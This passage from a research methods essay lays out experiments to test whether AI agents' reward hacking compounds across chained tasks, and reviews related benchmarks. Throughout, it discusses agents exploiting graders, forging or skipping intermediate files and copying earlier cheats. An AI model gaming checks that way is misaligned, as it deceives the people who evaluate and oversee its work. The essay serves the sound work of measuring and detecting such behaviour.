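At step 3 of log forensics, for example, the agent looks up the contents of the requests listed at step 2. In the alone condition, it gets a correct list and has no record of step 2. With files only, it gets the list it made at step 2 but starts a new conversation. With context only, it can see how it did step 2 but works from a correct list. In the full chain, it has both its own list and the record of step 2. The instructions, tools and grader are the same in all four conditions, and the agent learns of one step at a time.

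The design varies files and context separately because an early mistake can survive in either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists intermediate tables, partial code edits, stored hypotheses and plans among the places where such mistakes persist. Clearing the context removes a mistaken plan but leaves a faulty table in the files, while supplying correct files replaces the table but leaves the plan in context.

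In the context-only condition, if the evaluator gives the agent the correct list after step 2, the agent learns whether its own list was right, which an agent in the full chain never does. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing each step from a different instance, so that step 3 comes with a list from another log. The drawback is that the agent has to get to know new data at every step.

When only files carry over between steps, the instructions and files must contain everything an honest agent needs. Sinha and colleagues note that showing a model only its latest turns suits tasks without long-range dependencies. If a rule appeared only at step 1, an agent with a fresh context could unknowingly break it at step 4, and the classifier might record this as an exploit.

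### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the per-step exploit rate each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. The last column is for an added condition, described below, in which the evaluator writes the agent's history.

| Explanation | Alone | Files only | Context only | Full chain | Planted history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Same at every step | Same as alone | Same as alone | Same as alone | No effect |
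| Step type | Higher at certain steps | Same as alone | Same as alone | Same as alone | No effect |
| Carry-over | Baseline | Baseline | Higher after an exploit, discovery or failure | Higher after an exploit, discovery or failure | Higher after a dishonest one |
| Added ways to cheat | Baseline | Higher, through faked or skipped steps | Baseline | Higher, through faked or skipped steps | No effect |
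| Faulty earlier files | Baseline | Higher after a failed step | Baseline | Higher after a failed step | No effect |

At the first step there is no earlier file or record, so all four conditions should give the same rate. A difference there would point to a fault in the set-up.

If either repetition or step type explains the exploits, the chained and independent conditions should have equal exploit rates. These two explanations can be distinguished by the exploit rates on steps run alone. If compounding those rates gives the same share of full chains with an exploit as the one observed, chaining itself has not increased exploitation.

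Several explanations may be partly right. Suppose agents exploit at step 4 in 4% of runs when the step is run alone, 5% with files only, 7% with context only and 11% in the full chain (invented figures). Files alone add 1 percentage point and context alone adds 3, but both together add 7, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if, for instance, an agent forges a file only when it remembers that an earlier forgery went unnoticed.

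When agents use their own files, faulty files and added ways to cheat both raise the reward hacking rate. Evaluators can separate these causes by running another set of single steps, in which the agent gets a faulty file from another agent's honest but failed attempt. The agent has bad input but no earlier step to fake, so any rise above the alone condition comes from the bad input. The rest of the rise in the files-only condition would then come mainly from the added ways to cheat. Researchers should also repeat the comparison without the rule that flags missing earlier files, because that rule seldom applies to single steps.

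Clearing the record in the files-only condition doesn't rule out carry-over, because Hu and colleagues' relays showed that cheating can spread through code alone. Researchers would still have to check the files for copied exploits or comments defending them.

### Planted histories

In the four conditions, agents create their own histories, so selection could still be mistaken for carry-over. The evaluator can prevent this by planting a history. At a chosen step, the evaluator shows the agent a record of the earlier steps, randomly chosen to be honest or to contain an exploit. Agents receive the same correct files whichever record they see.

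The records should come from the same model's real runs, since Vaid's agents copied cheats by other agents far more often than cheats by the experimenters. Ideally both versions branch from one run just before the exploit. If a model never exploits, the evaluator would have to borrow a dishonest record from another model, which would make a null result harder to interpret.

Two variations would help identify the kind of carry-over. In one, the evaluator moves or removes the file the earlier exploit used, to test whether the agent had only learned the file's location. In the other, the record shows failed honest attempts, to test whether failure alone is enough to produce carry-over.

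### Varying the order of steps

In Thaman's chains, the type of task changes with its position, but the task descriptions allow some reordering. In performance optimization, steps 4, 5 and 6 all test or report on the program optimized at step 3, so they could come in any of six orders. In log forensics, step 5 asks for a repair script but does not list any file from an earlier step as an input. If the instructions describe the fault, an agent could write the script first, and the six steps could come in 15 orders in which each step has its listed inputs.

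If the exploits still occur on the repair script when it moves to position 1, the likely cause is the script's hidden check or its difficulty. If they stay at position 5 no matter which step is there, the cause is something that builds up along the chain. In the context-only condition, the evaluator supplies every input from a separate instance, so the steps can be put in any order.

Changing the order can also expose faults in the grader. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes testing graders by inserting seven kinds of defect, one at a time, and checking whether the test suite detects each one. One kind uses stored information that makes the verdict depend on grading order. The unmodified grader serves as a control for false alarms. Before running any agents, researchers could grade the same saved outputs in several orders and check that the verdicts match.

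### Time limits and strict checks

Each step should have the same time limit in every condition, and unused time should not roll over to later steps. Otherwise late steps could be rushed, or early cheating could leave more time for late steps, which would make honest work on them easier and hide some of the carry-over.

Strict checks can also stop the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. If the harness rejects a forged file and ends the chain, the agent has no chance to forge a second one. If it reports the rejection, the agent learns that forgery doesn't work. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of continuing software development, uses an arrangement that would avoid both effects. It copies the agent's code after each task and grades the copy elsewhere while the agent carries on. In a test of reward hacking, the forged file would then pass to the next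 step, and the grader would deny credit without telling the agent.

Researchers should record separately whether the agent attempted an exploit, whether the exploit would have passed the visible check, and whether it earned credit, because final results are a poor guide to conduct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of agents in a simulated airline service. In that study, between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed the database broke policy even when the database ended in the correct state.

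### How many chains the experiment needs

The sample sizes and costs here are calculations for this design and do not come from Thaman's paper. Suppose researchers want to tell an exploit rate of 4% of chains in one condition from 8% in another. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of chains in each condition is about:

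*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.04 and *p*₂ = 0.08, *n* is about 550. If a chain costs as much as one of Thaman's episodes ($5 to $50), 550 chains would cost $2,750 to $27,500, and four conditions would cost $11,000 to $110,000 for a single model. If an episode is instead a single step, six-step chains would cost six times as much.

Analysing steps instead of chains gives six observations per six-step chain, but they aren't independent, because the same agent produced them on related data. Statisticians call such a group a cluster and multiply the required number of observations by a design effect:

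1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*m* is the number of steps in the chain, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every step in a chain gives the same result. The table shows what it would take to distinguish a rate of 4% of steps from a rate of 8%.

| ρ | Design effect | Steps per condition | Six-step chains per condition | Cost at $5 to $50 a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
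| 0 | 1.0 | 550 | 92 | $460 to $4,600 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 825 | 138 | $690 to $6,900 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 1,375 | 230 | $1,150 to $11,500 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 3,300 | 550 | $2,750 to $27,500 |

Most of this saving comes from looking for a larger effect. If steps are independent and the exploit rates are 4% and 8% per step, 22% and 39% of six-step chains would contain an exploit, and about 104 chains would be enough to tell those apart without analyzing individual steps. Rates of 4% and 8% per chain correspond to about 0.7% and 1.4% per step, and detecting that difference from the steps would still take about 540 chains. Per-step analysis therefore doesn't greatly reduce the number of chains needed to study rare exploits, but it does show where in the chain they occur.

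A higher starting exploit rate helps more. Distinguishing an exploit rate of 10% of chains from one of 20% takes about 200 chains per condition, so it makes sense to begin with Thaman's hard variants and with models known to exploit often. The results might not carry over to models that rarely exploit.

Two of the four conditions keep the agent's record and two don't, so all four contribute to the estimate of the record's effect. If that effect is the same whichever files the agent uses, about 275 chains per condition would detect a difference between rates of 4% and 8%. Testing whether the files and the record reinforce each other would take about 1,100 chains per condition to detect an extra 4 percentage points.

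The part of the design with planted histories needs the fewest runs. If agents exploited at 4% of steps, only about 100 of 550 chains would contain an exploit before step 6, whereas planting puts one in every run. If a planted exploit raised the exploit rate at the next step from 10% to 30%, about 60 runs in each group would be enough to detect the increase.

### Tests that supply correct intermediate results

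Researchers have already used parts of this design to study why agents fail. Deng and colleagues' benchmark has 98 development tasks from seven public software projects. Agents start each task either from the project's correct code (the independent setting) or from code that includes their own earlier changes (the continuous setting). Scores fell from over 80% in the independent setting to at most 38% in the continuous setting. On one project, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

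In the independent setting, agents could do most of the work when they started from good code. In the continuous setting, they kept adding new features but increasingly broke existing ones, which suggests that damage to their own code caused much of the fall in performance. But the agents' files and history changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested agents on a seven-stage pipeline that leads from videos of fruit flies to a statistical test of whether activating certain neurons changes how the flies walk. The agents tried each stage alone and then the whole pipeline, with three trials of each.

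Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved the final statistical stage in isolation but failed it in all three full runs. When the researchers gave its finished program correct inputs from every earlier stage, the final stage passed in two of the three runs, and its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.93, where 1 is a pass. Bad inputs therefore explained most of the failure. When the researchers corrected only the first stage, which tracks the flies, all three runs still failed.

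Bad inputs explained only part of the drop in performance. The researchers graded three other stages without using the agent's earlier outputs, and agents still did worse on them in the full pipeline. In the full pipeline, agents also wrote simpler programs and made formatting errors that they had not made on single stages. A larger job can thus lower performance even without a faulty file, and the context-only condition would measure this kind of effect.

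To test for reward hacking, the evaluator would have to supply the correct files before the agents write their programs. Horstmann and colleagues put the files into programs that the agents had already written. This shows whether a program works with correct inputs, but not whether the agent would have behaved differently if it had received them.

### HospitalBench

The robotics benchmark in *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full design, although it measures failure rather than cheating. It has ten chores in a simulated hospital, each a chain of five dependent tasks. In one chore, a robot parks a trolley of surgical instruments, picks up a pair of forceps and lays it in the right place. Language models control the robot by choosing actions such as driving or picking up objects.

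Its protocol tests whether each link in a chain is real. A scripted robot completes the tasks up to the link, and the evaluator shifts the result within its permitted tolerance. For example, if the trolley may stop up to 8 centimetres from its mark, the evaluator moves it to other positions within that range. The link counts as measured only if, after the shift, a fixed replay of the next task always fails and a version that looks at the scene again always succeeds. Replays without a shift must also succeed.

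The same idea could work for software chains. An evaluator could replace the time window from step 1 of log forensics with a valid window from another instance, then submit a saved answer to step 2. If the saved answer still passed, step 2 would not depend on step 1. This test would catch links that are easy to guess, like the version comparison in Thaman's smaller chains.

If the model fails a task in the chain during calibration, the protocol also has evaluators run that task alone. They start it from the scripted robot's saved state and give the model any facts it should have carried forward. If the model still fails, they attribute the failure to the task's difficulty rather than to its link with earlier tasks. A planned control would run every task after the first both alone and in the chain with the same model.

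This design is still mostly a plan. Jena and colleagues have measured one of the 40 links, using the scripted robot on an earlier version of the chore, and have no results from the planned control. They report 15 runs by three models, with one run for each combination of model, chore and starting state. The number of runs still going after each of tasks 1 to 5 was 15, 8, 4, 2 and 2.

Despite the apparent steep decline, the failure rate among runs that reached each task was fairly steady from task 2 to task 4: 7 of 15, 4 of 8 and 2 of 4. Both remaining runs passed task 5. Every run passed task 1, where the prompt spelled out the scripted robot's actions. The counts are far too small, and the chores too different, to establish that the rate is constant.

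A card in the first picture named the forceps the surgeon wanted to keep, and the robot later had to take the other pair. In four of the five runs where the robot picked up forceps, it took the curved pair, which was correct from one starting state and wrong from the other. Those four results would be the same whether the model always preferred the curved pair or sometimes remembered the card. Researchers who plant an exploit in a model's history should likewise vary which shortcut it uses, so that they don't mistake the model's usual choice for an effect of that history.

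HospitalBench ends a run at the first failed task. In a study of reward hacking, this would hide exploits by struggling agents. Jena and colleagues plan a version that resets the scene to a correct state after a failure and continues, which is equivalent to supplying correct files for the next step.

### What to publish

With the following details, readers could repeat most of the calculations for a chained test of reward hacking.

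| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Hazard at each step | Chains that reached the step without an exploit, and how many had their first exploit there |
| Chain counts | Chains run and chains with an exploit, for each model, length and task family |
| Lone steps | Exploit rate for each type of step, kept apart from the chains |
| Context rule | What the agent can see of earlier steps, and what the harness summarises or discards |
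| File rule | Whose files the next step uses, and what happens after a failure |
| Time rule | The limit for each step or chain, and whether the agent knows it |
| Attempts | Attempted exploits, exploits that passed the visible check, and exploits that earned credit |
| Grader and links | Results of tests with inserted faults, reordered steps and altered files |

Results from small samples should be reported as counts as well as percentages. Jena and colleagues report counts without intervals where they have only one run. They also state which links they have measured and which they have checked only on paper.

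Run logs matter most, because other researchers can use them to recount exploits under different rules. Jena and colleagues say they will release the logs of their 15 runs and the script that produces every number in the paper. Evaluators who need to keep a grader private can still publish a table listing each event's model, seed, condition, step, time and triggered rule. That would be enough to calculate the hazards and check whether a few chains account for most of the exploits.
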